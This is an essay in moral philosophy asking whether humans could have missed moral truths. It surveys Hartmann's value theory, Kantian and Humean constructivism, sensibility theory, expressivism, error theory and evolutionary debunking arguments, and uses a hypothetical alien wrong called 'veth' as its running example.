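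A few people usually see a value before others do. Hartmann says the newest values have no settled names because no community has yet lived by them. He thought that Nietzsche had passionately glimpsed some of them and exaggerated them, and that a philosopher's job was to go back and examine them calmly.

Scheler tried to explain how a value spreads from these few to a group. He thought people learn values mainly from exemplary persons, and he named the hero, the genius and the saint as the types that guide human development. A follower doesn't have to copy what the exemplar does. An admirer of Francis of Assisi need not preach to birds, but through loving Francis he may come to feel the worth of what Francis cared about. This account is plausible, but it explains the spread of illusions equally well, since people have also loved tyrants and frauds. It also doesn't explain what the follower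 is doing before he feels the value himself, a gap that the contemporary philosopher Agnes Callard has tried to fill.

Hartmann thought that knowledge of values was still "in a rudimentary stage" and that nobody could deduce particular values from a view of the whole, the way chemists predicted several elements from gaps in the periodic table. The nearest he comes to a method is to look at pairs of values that pull against each other. He thought that our sense of value leads us to search for a synthesis of the two even when we cannot yet make one out. Cicovacki quotes his examples of a justice that is also loving and a pride that is also humble. This method suggests where to look for undiscovered values, but it doesn't identify them or guarantee that there are any to find.

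### Strength and height

Hartmann ordered values mainly by *strength* and *height*. A value's strength shows in how bad it is to violate it, and its height shows in how much merit there is in fulfilling it. Trustworthiness is a strong value, because people despise a breach of trust but give little credit to someone merely for keeping his word. Heroism is a high value, because people admire heroes but don't despise those who aren't heroic.

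He thought that the two orderings run in roughly opposite directions, so that the worst wrongs are against the lowest values and the greatest merit attaches to the highest, because the higher values depend on the lower ones. Murder and theft attack life and property, without which people can achieve very little else, whereas someone who lacks the highest virtues endangers nobody. Hartmann admits that the law does not hold everywhere. For example, it cannot be used to compare goods with virtues, because anyone who destroys another person's goods also commits an injustice.

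Hartmann infers from the law that only the lowest moral values can sensibly take the form of commandments, and that the most basic of these are prohibitions. Nobody can command personal love, for example. If humans have missed a high value, then, they have missed something splendid but probably broken no rule, whereas missing a strong value would be more like never having noticed that theft is wrong.

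His theory also gives some reason to expect few undiscovered values of the strong kind, since a community that kept violating one should see much else collapse. We would then be unlikely to discover a wrong like Veth, which is grave and which people commit nearly every day. I would not put much weight on this argument, because slaveholding societies lasted for centuries, and it seems that a community can keep good order among some of its members while treating the others appallingly.

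### Love of the remotest

Hartmann's main example of a value that people had only just begun to recognise is "love of the remotest". He took the name from Nietzsche, who chose *Fernstenliebe* to contrast with *Nächstenliebe*, the ordinary German word for love of one's neighbour. The remotest are people of the far future. They cannot return this love or do anything for the people who feel it, whom they will have forgotten. Hartmann still thought that the living are responsible for the burdens they leave to later generations, and complained that the statesmen of his day considered only immediate needs.

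He considered this love unusually hard to acquire. Most virtues require people to overcome a weakness, but this one also requires them to restrain a virtue, because they have to stop giving all their care to those who are near. When they do, he says, the values "remain what they are" and only people's feeling for how the values rank has shifted.

Hartmann himself credits Plato with having seen this value clearly, in the *Symposium*'s account of people who live for a work that will outlast them, so it is not as new as the label suggests. At best, it came back into view after a long absence. That fits the idea of a wandering circle quite well, but it is not an example of a value that nobody had ever felt.

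A more serious difficulty is that Hartmann also claimed to see value in inequality. He wrote that love of the remotest must favour the strong and aspiring over those who are sinking, and that people not only are unequal in moral potential but *ought* to be, since humanity advances through its best members. He added that nobody may treat the person nearby merely as a means, and that giving up neighbour-love altogether would damage future people too. Even so, many readers today will accept the responsibility to future generations and recoil from the praise of inequality. Hartmann reported both as things that a developed sense of value reveals. If that sense misled him about one, it is hard to see how he could have told from the feeling alone that it was right about the other.

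### Discovery or creation

Nietzsche would have denied that there were values to discover. His Zarathustra teaches that "valuing is creating" and that things have value only because people value them. On this view, Nietzsche invented love of the remotest rather than discovering it. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin held a less dramatic version of this view, which Cicovacki quotes to contrast with Hartmann's. Berlin thought that people create values in the struggle to master themselves, their society and nature, so values are relative to the cultures that produce them.

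Small describes two replies Hartmann makes to Nietzsche. The first is that if people can make values, they can also unmake them. Values would then be as arbitrary as fantasies, and Nietzsche's achievement would vanish because he would have opened up no new realm to explore. The second is that Nietzsche accused conventional morality of *falsifying* values, and nobody can falsify something unless there is a true version of it.

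The second reply is effective against Nietzsche, although a more careful follower could avoid it by saying only that conventional morality works against his own values. The first is weaker. Nietzsche might accept that there is no realm to explore, and things that people make need not be arbitrary. Karl Popper, whom Cicovacki also discusses, thought that values, theories and problems are products of the human mind but have laws of their own. People invented chess, for instance, and have been discovering things about it ever since. Somebody could likewise discover an unnoticed consequence of values that people had created. Hartmann would object that this still makes values depend on us, which is true, but it does not make them fantasies.

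Small also objects to how Hartmann recognises a real value. Hartmann relies on a feeling for value, which Small argues is no better a criterion than the instinct Nietzsche appealed to. The only difference is Hartmann's further claim that the values exist whether or not anyone feels them.

It is hard to say what observation could support that claim. If two isolated societies arrived at the same value, they might both have discovered it, but they might also have invented it to meet similar needs, as isolated societies have invented similar boats. If they arrived at different values, Hartmann could say that their circles lay over different areas, so his theory fits either result. People who come to feel a value usually think it was there all along, but this doesn't show that they discovered it. Someone who learns to love wilderness will judge that wilderness was worth protecting in 1400, whether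 she has found a value or made one.

Hartmann's law of strength and height looks more promising, since he drew it from the morality of the Greeks, the Christians and modern Europe, and anthropologists could check it elsewhere. If it held among peoples with no connection to Europe, it would be hard to dismiss as a local invention. But Hartmann himself explains the law by saying that basic values support the others, and any people who wanted their society to last would have reason to condemn most severely whatever threatened to destroy it, whether or not values exist in a timeless realm.

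The best evidence would probably come from creatures very unlike us. If they had different needs and emotions, and had long held a value that humans came to feel only later, shared human nature could not explain the agreement. But the value might still be one that any creature capable of valuing would tend to create. So observation could make it implausible that a value is one culture's whim, but I don't see how it could distinguish a value that exists independently of all valuers from one that all valuers would arrive at.

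In *Moral Phenomena*, the first volume of the *Ethics*, Hartmann considers the fact that people once did not know the commandment to love one's neighbour. Either they were ignorant of a law that already held, or the law came into being when they first accepted it. "Facts, therefore, can here teach us nothing," he writes, and the choice depends on which theory is tenable in its consequences. Those who think moral principles are absolute must prove that something in them is undeniably certain, while those who think people made them must explain how they arose and why they came to seem absolute. Hartmann's appeal to feeling does not meet the first demand, because people who feel equally certain often disagree.

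## Views on which moral truth depends on minds or does not exist

Someone who rejects Hartmann's timeless realm of values can still think that humans have more to learn about morality. People are ignorant of many things that depend on minds, including much of what follows from their own commitments. How much they could have missed about morality depends on which minds make moral claims true, and how.

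The basic idea, as Erdur states it in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, is that acts are right or wrong ultimately because some of our fundamental judgments license or forbid them. Murder isn't wrong just because people think so, but if our judgments were radically different, moral truths would be too. The usual objection is that genocide would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Erdur accepts this objection but thinks that realists make a similar mistake. Saying that slavery is wrong because 2 plus 2 equals 4 gives a reason that has nothing to do with slavery, and she thinks that appealing to an independent moral reality is no better. Realists can reply that they are explaining what wrongness is, and that the reasons against slavery are what it does to the slaves. But constructivists can defend their own view the same way, so the objection about genocide is less decisive than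 it first looks.

### Kantian constructivism

Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains. Realists think instead that some ways of reasoning about morality are correct because they track moral facts. Korsgaard's main objection to realism is that it doesn't explain why moral facts have authority over us. If it is simply a fact that deception is wrong, somebody who knows this can still ask why it should stop her from deceiving people, and citing another fact of the same kind won't help. Korsgaard thinks the answer has to come from the activity of reasoning itself.

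Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argues for this roughly as follows. Humans can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need a reason to act, not merely an urge. They get reasons from their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. The encyclopedia's example is Guy, a music teacher, American citizen and Robert's best friend, who has obligations to his pupils, fellow citizens and Robert. These roles give him reasons only because he endorses them on reflection. He could stop endorsing any of them, but he can't stop needing reasons to act. So whenever he treats something as worth doing, he also values his own capacity for reflective choice, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls "humanity". Other people have this capacity too, so consistency requires Guy to value it in them. In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, she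 concludes that human beings are valuable and that "Enlightenment morality is true."

Korsgaard notes in *Fellow Creatures* that Kant identifies "humanity" with rational nature, so the word is misleading here. If the argument works, it applies to any species that can reflect on its reasons, including the visitors who reported veth.

Humans could then miss a moral truth in the way that they miss a theorem. Perhaps the common way of ending a conversation manipulates the listener, and no human has noticed that it fails Kant's test, which requires that everyone could endorse the principle behind an act as a universal law. The visitors could set out the derivation, and humans could check it without sharing any of the visitors' feelings. A strange moral discovery would then be much easier to recognise, since people would have something closer to a proof than to a set of cases.

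An unconceived *good* is harder to fit into Korsgaard's view, on which people confer value on their ends by rationally choosing them. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we "express the value we necessarily place upon ourselves". This view is incompatible with Hartmann's picture of a value that exists before anyone feels it. There could be worthwhile ends that nobody has thought to choose, but their worth would still come from the beings who might choose them.

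Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. Even if the capacity to choose is a condition of anything's being valuable, it may not be valuable itself, just as a jury can make a defendant legally guilty without being guilty itself. Korsgaard replies that some standards are built into being a certain kind of thing, so that a building that gives no shelter isn't really a house, and a being that systematically ignores the principles of rational choice isn't really an agent. Another objection is that Guy might value his own humanity and be indifferent to Robert's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are not private mental objects, so Robert's reasons can count for Guy. But Guy could understand Robert's reasons fully and still ask why they should count for him.

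Even if the argument succeeds, the standard objection is that it yields little morality. Aristotelian critics accuse Kantians of empty formalism, because universal principles of reason seem to give little guidance on what to do in a particular situation. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian constructivist, accepts that the content is limited. She starts from beings who reason but are finite and vulnerable, and who have no instinct or god to coordinate their actions in advance. To reason with each other, they must rely on principles that others could follow. A group of such beings could not all live by a principle that aims to undermine the agency of some members, so O'Neill derives prohibitions on harming, coercing and deceiving others. She thinks many other moral questions need more substantive arguments.

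Humans had already thought of those prohibitions. If reason alone yields little more than O'Neill allows, there are probably few surprising principles left to derive. There may still be many surprising applications, because what undermines a being's agency depends on how it is built. For example, a tone of voice that mildly annoys humans might leave a visitor unable to think for a week, and using it to win an argument would then be a kind of coercion.

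A Kantian can derive more moral conclusions by adding facts about human bodies, families and needs, but those conclusions may not bind creatures who lack those features. Therefore, the more confident we can be that every reasoning species could derive a moral truth, the less likely it is that humans have overlooked it.

O'Neill also holds that reason has a history, because people work out its principles through continuing public criticism. According to the encyclopedia, this requires an account on which truth and objective knowledge can change over time. On such an account, a principle that people establish next century might not have been true all along, so people could make moral progress even if their ancestors had not missed any moral truth.

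### Humean constructivism

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that moral truths come from the standpoint of an agent, but she denies that every agent's standpoint contains a commitment to morality. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's 2008 definition of a reason. Roughly, a consideration is a reason for someone to do something if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, describe the core intuition of metanormative constructivism as the idea that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true.

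This still allows for mistakes. Suppose a woman thinks she has good reason to spare animals pain when she can do so with little sacrifice, and she buys eggs from caged hens because she has never wondered how hens live. By her own standards she has a reason to buy different eggs, but she doesn't know it. On Street's view, people discover moral truths mostly by working out what follows from their values and the facts.

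Implications can be very hard to find, so thinking a little harder may not be enough. The rules of ruler-and-compass geometry always made it impossible to trisect every angle, but mathematicians proved this only in 1837, using algebra that the Greeks did not have. Human values might likewise have implications that people could recognise only with a concept they haven't yet developed. Veth could be wrong for humans in this sense if its wrongness follows from what they already care about.

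Street rules out any moral truth that has no basis in what the agent values. Her best-known illustration is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values torturing people for fun. He has all the facts and his values don't conflict with one another. A Kantian has to say that Caligula has made a mistake in reasoning. Street thinks he hasn't, and that he has conclusive reasons to torture people.

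Street's view is less permissive about real people than it sounds. Actual sadists generally also want other things, such as friends or a good opinion of themselves, and what they value may give them reasons to stop that they have never noticed. Street can also say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop Caligula. But she can't say that he is missing a moral truth, and many people will consider that reason enough to reject her view.

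The visitors may likewise be right, by the standard of their values, that veth is a serious wrong, while humans are right by theirs that it is harmless. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* quotes Street's claim that no standard "independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" determines whose sense of "good" is better. Timothy Williamson replies that two communities could mean different things by "good" and both state truths that don't depend on minds. The example alone therefore doesn't refute realism, and Street relies elsewhere on an evolutionary argument against it.

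On Street's view, humans who hear about veth should ask whether anything they already value counts against it. If nothing does, they have learned only about the visitors, though they might still avoid veth out of politeness.

Moral truths of this sort may seem too accidental to take seriously, since humans with a different history would have had different ones. Street compares moral commitments with love. A man might never have met his wife, but this doesn't make his love for her feel optional. Michael Bratman objects that the comparison shows only how strongly love moves people, not that it has authority over them. Hopster (2017) builds on Street's view to explain moral objectivity in terms of our attitudes instead of independence from them. If humans share enough of their starting values, most humans could be wrong about what those values require, and one human could correct another. Hopster's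 approach is less useful for explaining objectivity between species that start from different values.

### Sensibility theory

Sensibility theorists think that values are real features of situations, but that only a being with suitable emotions can notice them. Humour is a useful comparison. People sometimes laugh at jokes that aren't funny and miss ones that are, so being funny is more like *meriting* amusement than getting a laugh. But it is hard to see how a creature that had never been amused could understand what makes jokes funny. It could learn to predict laughter, much as the anthropologists learned to predict when the visitors would say "veth".

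*Unscrutable Morality* (Hunt 2020) traces this approach to David Hume, Adam Smith and the Earl of Shaftesbury. John McDowell, its leading modern defender, describes a person with good moral responses as having "a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement" that situations impose on behaviour. On this view, a callous person who is excellent at logic may fail to see that a situation requires kindness, and giving him more premises may not help.

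Humans could therefore miss a moral truth because they have never directed an emotion they already have at the right thing. Perhaps the funerals that count as veth merit shame, but nobody has ever felt ashamed of one. Recognizing a moral truth might also require an unfamiliar mixture of familiar emotions. Hunt observes that emotions tend to blend, so that a person feels a single joyful amazement rather than separate joy and amazement, and he suggests that such blends may reveal moral truths of their own. Or veth might merit an emotion that humans can't feel.

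Information alone would not fix this. The philosopher David Chalmers asks what an ideal reasoner could work out from a complete description of the physical world and everyone's experiences. He allows that if sensibility theory is true, the reasoner would need "a big heart as well as a big brain". Hunt argues that even having both wouldn't be enough for one mind to know every moral truth. He also points out that imagining an emotion is different from having it. Somebody who vividly imagines another person's righteous indignation may admire that person without feeling indignant. Likewise, humans who watched the visitors recoil from a funeral could have a strong emotional response to the visitors but none to the funeral.

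The main difficulty is saying which emotions a thing merits. Defining them as the emotions a good judge would feel helps only if there is some way to identify good judges. The visitors may be more perceptive than humans, or they may just be squeamish about funerals. McDowell thinks that nobody can assess a moral sensibility from outside every such sensibility. This is plausible enough when humans argue with each other, since they can appeal to responses they share. With veth, however, humans lack the relevant response, and the visitors can't assess their own from outside it.

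Sensibility theorists also need to say whose emotions count. If wrongness is what merits certain human emotions, there can't be a wrong that humans are emotionally incapable of recognising, and the visitors' word must refer to something other than wrongness. If the emotions of any species count, humans may be missing a great deal, but it is less clear that what they are missing should govern their behaviour.

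### Expressivism and the thought that one might be wrong

In 1936 the philosopher A. J. Ayer claimed that "stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false and is more like saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of horror. If moral language did nothing more than this, there would be no moral truths for humans to have missed. But people use moral sentences in ways they can't use exclamations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people use moral sentences as premises in arguments, turn them into questions, and call them true.

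Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to explain these uses while keeping Ayer's idea that moral judgments express attitudes. It relies on a deflationary theory of truth, on which calling a claim true adds little or nothing to making the claim. Somebody who condemns torture can therefore say it is true that torture is wrong. Blackburn can also say that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. He takes this as a moral claim, meaning that people's disapproval isn't among the reasons cruelty is wrong.

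It is less obvious how Blackburn can make sense of "I may be wrong". A realist who says this about a moral belief worries that the belief doesn't match the facts. Blackburn starts instead with qualities he admires in people who make judgments, including information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that others hold bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that this never happens to him. When he worries that he is wrong, he worries that some of his opinions come from such defects, and that he would give up those opinions if he improved.

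This account extends naturally to unconceived truths. An expressivist who says that there may be wrongs nobody has thought of can be expressing the suspicion that humans with more knowledge and imagination would condemn things that nobody now minds. They might even need new concepts to do so. An expressivist can therefore allow for nearly all the oversights that a realist would expect in practice.

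Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that the account fails in one kind of case. He calls a belief *stable* if the person who holds it would keep it through every change they would consider an improvement. A fundamental error is a stable belief that is mistaken. Suppose Tom thinks that foreigners' pain hardly matters, and would still think so however much he improved by his own standards. An expressivist can say that Tom is fundamentally mistaken, because she doesn't accept his starting point. But if she wonders whether one of her own stable beliefs is mistaken, Blackburn's account seems to give her no reason to worry, since no improvement would lead her to give it up. Egan concludes that if quasi-realism is true, each of us can conclude that we can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can.

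The objection matters more for some unconceived truths than for others. If humans have merely overlooked veth, better-informed humans would condemn it, and Blackburn can explain the suspicion that humans have overlooked it. He has more trouble explaining the suspicion that veth is wrong and that nobody would ever see this, however much they improved by human standards. A realist can easily say that humans may be in that position, but an expressivist has to explain what attitude she would express by saying so. She could perhaps count gaining the visitors' emotions as an improvement in sensitivity, but only if she already has some reason to admire a sensitivity that she doesn't understand.

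Blackburn replies that Egan confuses a change that *is* an improvement with one that the believer would *regard* as an improvement. A stable belief survives every change that the believer would regard as an improvement, but it might not survive a real improvement that looked to the believer like corruption. So the expressivist can worry that she is in Tom's position.

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, agrees with Blackburn about the confusion but thinks Blackburn hasn't answered the objection, because he never says exactly what state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses. Ridge also makes Egan's definition more precise. A person could change in a series of steps, approving of each when she took it, and end up with views that would have appalled her at the start. Ridge therefore asks whether a belief would survive every series of changes that the believer would regard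 as improvements when she made them. If it would, she has no rational way to abandon it, so this is the version of the objection that an expressivist needs to answer.

Ridge's own answer depends on the word "might". One of Egan's examples is a passenger who checks the road and tells the driver that she doesn't think any cars are coming, but that she might be mistaken. On Ridge's account, "might" is roughly about which beliefs acceptable standards would permit given the available evidence. He argues that Egan's challenge conflates what *could* happen with what *would* happen. This looks promising, because a person can be confident that no improvement would change her mind while admitting that her evidence doesn't guarantee it. But it is less clear that his answer captures the more radical doubt, in which she is certain that no improvement would change her mind and still wonders whether she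 is wrong.

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, concentrates on the charge that quasi-realists are smug. He treats smugness as a vice in moral conversation and argues that quasi-realists can show as much humility as they expect from others. This is a good defence of how they treat other people, but Egan's objection is about which doubts they can make sense of. They might do better to accept that they cannot make sense of the doubt Egan raises, and say that nobody could act on it anyway. That seems true, though a realist will answer that an error can exist even if nobody could ever do anything about it.

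### Error theory

J. L. Mackie thought that people who make moral statements are trying to describe objective facts, but that there are no such facts. This view is usually compared to atheism. Believers who say that God loves us are trying to state a fact, but atheists think nothing in the world would make the statement true. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie argued that objective moral properties would be "queer", meaning unlike anything else we know of. An act would somehow have built into it a demand that people do it or refrain from it, whatever they wanted. Richard Joyce, a more recent error theorist, also thinks that moral statements imply an authority over people that nothing in the world could supply.

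If this is right, humans have not missed any moral truths. Error theorists can reach this conclusion without investigating veth, because Mackie's argument is about what any moral fact would have to be like. By contrast, an atheist who had only examined the known religions and found them unconvincing would have to admit that there might be a god nobody had heard of. Mackie's argument also rules out moral facts nobody has thought of, but only if moral facts would need this peculiar authority. Someone who separates the existence of moral facts from their authority, as Finlay does, can agree that there are no built-in demands and still think there are wrongs to discover.

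People sometimes seem to see a moral truth for the first time. A landowner who visits her servants' quarters after twenty years, for example, may suddenly become convinced that she has been treating them wrongly. An error theorist can accept that she has learned how her servants live, pictured living that way herself, and noticed that she would never accept it for her own children. These may all be real discoveries. The error theorist denies only that she has also detected a further property, wrongness, in what she did.

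The error theorist then has to explain why it feels to her like a discovery. Mackie thought that people project their attitudes onto the things that provoke them, much as they call a fungus foul because it disgusts them. Joyce adds that thinking of a rule as objective helps people keep it when they are tempted to break it. If explanations like these are correct, she would feel that she had discovered something whether or not there were any moral facts, so the feeling would be poor evidence for realism, though not evidence against it.

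Many realists think they start with an advantage, because it is more obvious that torturing people for fun is wrong than that Mackie's premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how much common sense can settle. Many people expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving, but nobody counts this against Newton's correct prediction that it will go straight. Also, several studies meant to test whether ordinary people regard morality as objective seem instead to have tested whether they think moral truths are the same for every group. This is a fair criticism, but it supports constructivism more than error theory. People may have no settled opinion about stance-independence, but they are very sure that torturing people for fun is wrong. Constructivists can agree with them, while Mackie has to say that they are mistaken.

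Error theorists could still learn something useful from the visitors. Mackie thought that people invent morality, and a species with a longer history may have invented some better rules. If avoiding veth prevented quarrels and comforted the bereaved, humans would have good practical reasons to adopt the rule. Doing so would improve their funerals, but humans would not have discovered that the old ones were morally wrong.

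## Whether evolution cuts species off from moral truth

The visitors who reported veth would also be products of evolution, probably under very different pressures from ours. In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin thought that such a difference could affect conscience. He expected any animal with strong social instincts to develop a moral sense once it was about as intelligent as humans, because it would remember and regret the times it had followed a brief urge over a more lasting instinct. But its moral sense might differ from ours. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

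Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely want a milder way to limit its numbers. Darwin doubted this and pointed out in a note that many human societies had kept their numbers down by killing infant girls. Sidgwick assumed that a sufficiently intelligent species can reason its way out of the values it evolved with, and much of the modern debate is about whether he was right.

The entomologist Edward O. Wilson (1979) speaks as a learned termite in part of *Comparative Social Theory*. The termites' moral philosophers find it self-evident that darkness is lovely, that workers must not reproduce, that personal rights are evil, and that a sick termite should be glad to be eaten. Wilson uses them to argue that human morality is a tiny part of the space of possible moralities, and that this is hard to notice from inside it.

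Ruse and Wilson (1986) argue in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* that people's moral feelings come from inherited biases in how minds develop. Their best example is incest avoidance. Children who grow up together until about the age of six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later, even when they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim. An alien species with other biases might consider cannibalism and parricide highly moral. Ruse and Wilson add that humans would have the same moral feelings whether or not there were objective moral truths, which makes such truths "redundant". They also ask why, if such truths exist, our present stage of evolution should happen to match them, since cannibalism might in fact be obligatory.

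Like Mackie's account of projection, the charge of redundancy weakens the case for moral truths without showing that there are none.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street, the Humean constructivist, turned this worry into an argument that realists have been answering ever since. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, aims at anyone who believes in stance-independent truths about value. The argument goes like this:

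1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it has one.
3. If it has none, most of our value judgments are probably off track.
4. If it has one, selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped those truths, and this is a poor scientific hypothesis.
5. So realists cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution relates to value.

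For the first premise, Street points to judgments that people make nearly everywhere, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour calls for a favour in return. She argues that creatures who took a favour as a reason to harm whoever did it would have left few descendants, and no human society seems to have built its morality on that principle. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help those who have groomed them. On her account, selection shaped cruder tendencies, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, and these shaped people's later judgments, though genes do not fix anyone's considered opinions. If humans had evolved more like lions, a mother might not blame a male for killing her young, and human ethics would look very different.

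Street illustrates premise 3 with a boat. Someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides determine the course might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may answer, following Sidgwick, that people can reflect on their values, as a sailor can steer. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but says that it always tests some value judgments against others. If nearly all the judgments people started with were off track, they have been using bad judgments to correct other bad ones.

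This is slightly too quick, because even people with poor beliefs can notice that two of their beliefs conflict and that they must give up at least one. But they can't tell from the conflict alone which one to drop, and if their values were wrong but consistent, they would find no conflict. A realist who accepted premise 3 would have to conclude that there are many moral truths nobody has thought of, and that we have hardly any way to find them.

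Premise 4 concerns two explanations of why humans value what they do. On the *tracking account*, our ancestors did well because their value judgments were true. On the *adaptive link account*, they did well because those judgments led to useful behavior, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. Street prefers the second because it needs no independent truths and makes clear how the judgments helped. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but a non-natural moral truth can't injure anyone who fails to notice it. The adaptive link account also covers cases that the tracking account has trouble explaining. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many now think this tendency is mistaken, and if they are right, it can't have come from tracking moral truth.

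Naturalist realists can resist the argument that evolution cuts species off from moral truth. Sterelny and Fraser, in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, think that our moral concepts are neither hopeless nor fully vindicated, and that one important strand of moral thinking concerns facts about cooperation. If those are moral facts, evolution can explain how a species comes to track them, since an animal would benefit from knowing what holds its group together. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, also defends tracking and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

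Street thinks such replies only postpone the problem. Something has to determine that facts about cooperation are the moral ones. If our attitudes determine it, the view isn't realism in her sense, which is why she doesn't count Railton's account of a person's good as realist. If our attitudes don't determine it, the realist must explain how evolved creatures came to identify the right facts as moral. The challenge is fair, but it has shifted from how anybody could detect cooperation to why cooperation should matter morally, which naturalists would have to explain even if humans had not evolved.

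### The Argument from Symmetry

Shafer-Landau describes the worry as one about luck. A guess at the number of fish in the sea might be correct, but nobody should trust it. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, replies that some luck is harmless. Suppose that in 1515 Copernicus shows an elderly friend his evidence that the earth goes round the sun. The friend now knows it, although he would have believed the opposite if he had been born almost anywhere else. So a debunker has to show more than that humans would have had other moral beliefs if they had evolved differently.

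Bogardus thinks a better argument starts from disagreement. If your thermometer reads 70 degrees and mine reads 80, and I have no independent reason to favour mine, it would be arbitrary to trust it just because it is mine. Now take you and your thermometer away, and suppose I learn that my own thermometer could easily have read something else in this very room at this very temperature. Bogardus thinks I should be almost as worried. He applies the same reasoning to the "moral faculty", by which he means whatever in us produces moral sentiments, gut reactions and the like:

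1. Natural selection shaped our moral faculty to produce adaptive beliefs, not true ones.
2. So we can't say that if our species had evolved in another place or time, and had formed moral beliefs by the same method, those beliefs would have been true.
3. It is unclear whether we are in a better position to judge than the many versions of ourselves who could easily have existed and who disagree with us.
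4. So our moral beliefs do not count as knowledge, or at least it would be arbitrary to insist that they do.

According to Bogardus, the argument threatens anyone who thinks that all moral judgments rely on some intermediate mental state, such as a feeling of disgust, that the moral faculty supplies, because their view leaves them no other way to check that faculty. Rationalists, in his sense, think that people can sometimes see directly that an act is wrong, without relying on any feeling. If they are right, they can tell that they are better placed than a counterpart who disagrees, just as they can with a friend who gets an easy sum wrong. Believers in divine revelation can answer the argument in a similar way.

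Direct insight is hard to reconcile with naturalism, here the view that the methods of science are the only basic source of evidence. Bogardus concludes that naturalists must give up moral realism, accept a power of insight that would be very surprising if naturalism were true, or give up naturalism.

The exemption for rationalists looks too easy. The visitors might report that they just see that veth is wrong, and a hive-bee philosopher might report that she just sees her duty to her brothers. When two people report contradictory insights, at most one of them has a real insight, but the experience may feel the same to both. We can check the sum by counting apples, but rationalists have no equally neutral way to check a moral insight. A rationalist who knows that her counterparts would be just as confident therefore seems to need a further reason to think that the real insight is hers.

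### Three replies to the debunkers

David Enoch, who defends robust realism, accepts that moral truths did not cause our moral beliefs, but denies that any match between them must be a coincidence. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, and Enoch suggests survival could link moral beliefs to moral truths in a similar way. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, then many of the things they came to value really were good. This *third-factor account* challenges Street's claim that a realist who asserts a relation has to accept tracking.

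But other species could use the same argument. Darwin's bees could assume that the hive's survival is good and conclude that evolution had led them to sound views about killing their brothers. Enoch could answer that he is only explaining how people might be reliable, not deciding who is. His explanation still works only if he may assume that survival is good, which is one of the judgments in dispute.

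Enoch's account also offers little help with moral truths that humans have missed. It explains why evolution might have led us to truths connected with survival, but gives no reason to expect that evolution led us to any others. If veth has nothing to do with human survival, on Enoch's account it is a wrong that humans would be likely to miss.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Katia Vavova asks whether realists may rely on any of their moral beliefs in answering the debunker. If they must set them all aside, nobody can tell whether evolution pushed us away from the moral truth, because for all anyone knows morality requires exactly what helped our ancestors. The debunker can still object that we have no independent proof that our moral faculty is reliable, but the same is true of our senses, which we can check only by using them, so this objection leads to general scepticism.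 If realists may keep some moral beliefs, they can compare these with what evolution encouraged, and they will find that the two agree fairly well.

Street's own example of prejudice against outsiders counts against the tracking account only because many of us already think the prejudice is wrong. Someone who accepts that moral claim has good reason to distrust other feelings that evolved in the same way, but the debunker still needs a reason to distrust all of them.

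Debunkers reply that morality and perception differ. The evolutionary explanation of why animals see predators involves predators, whereas the explanation of why humans value their children need not involve any moral truth. Vavova's defenders can say that this argument still relies on the senses to show that the senses are reliable. Koon (2021) thinks that the discovery that morality evolved to promote cooperation does suggest that moral judgments are unreliable, if we accept *calibrationism*, which is roughly the view that people should be only as confident as their expected reliability warrants. For example, a pilot who learns that she is short of oxygen should doubt her fuel calculation even if she did it correctly. This comparison only partly helps the debunker. We know from independent checks that pilots short of oxygen make mistakes, but any record we have of how often evolved creatures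 make moral mistakes relies on somebody's moral judgments.

Realists can also attack the evolutionary premise itself. Street describes her argument as conditional on evolutionary speculations. She thinks their outlines are secure but doubts their details. The patterns she cites have other possible explanations. People everywhere have to raise children and rely on neighbours, so they might have learned similar lessons without inheriting them. The incest research is much better evidence, but it concerns one taboo, and an aversion to sleeping with one's own childhood companions doesn't by itself explain why people condemn strangers who sleep with theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* also separates the scientific question of where moral thinking came from from the philosophical question of what justifies moral principles.

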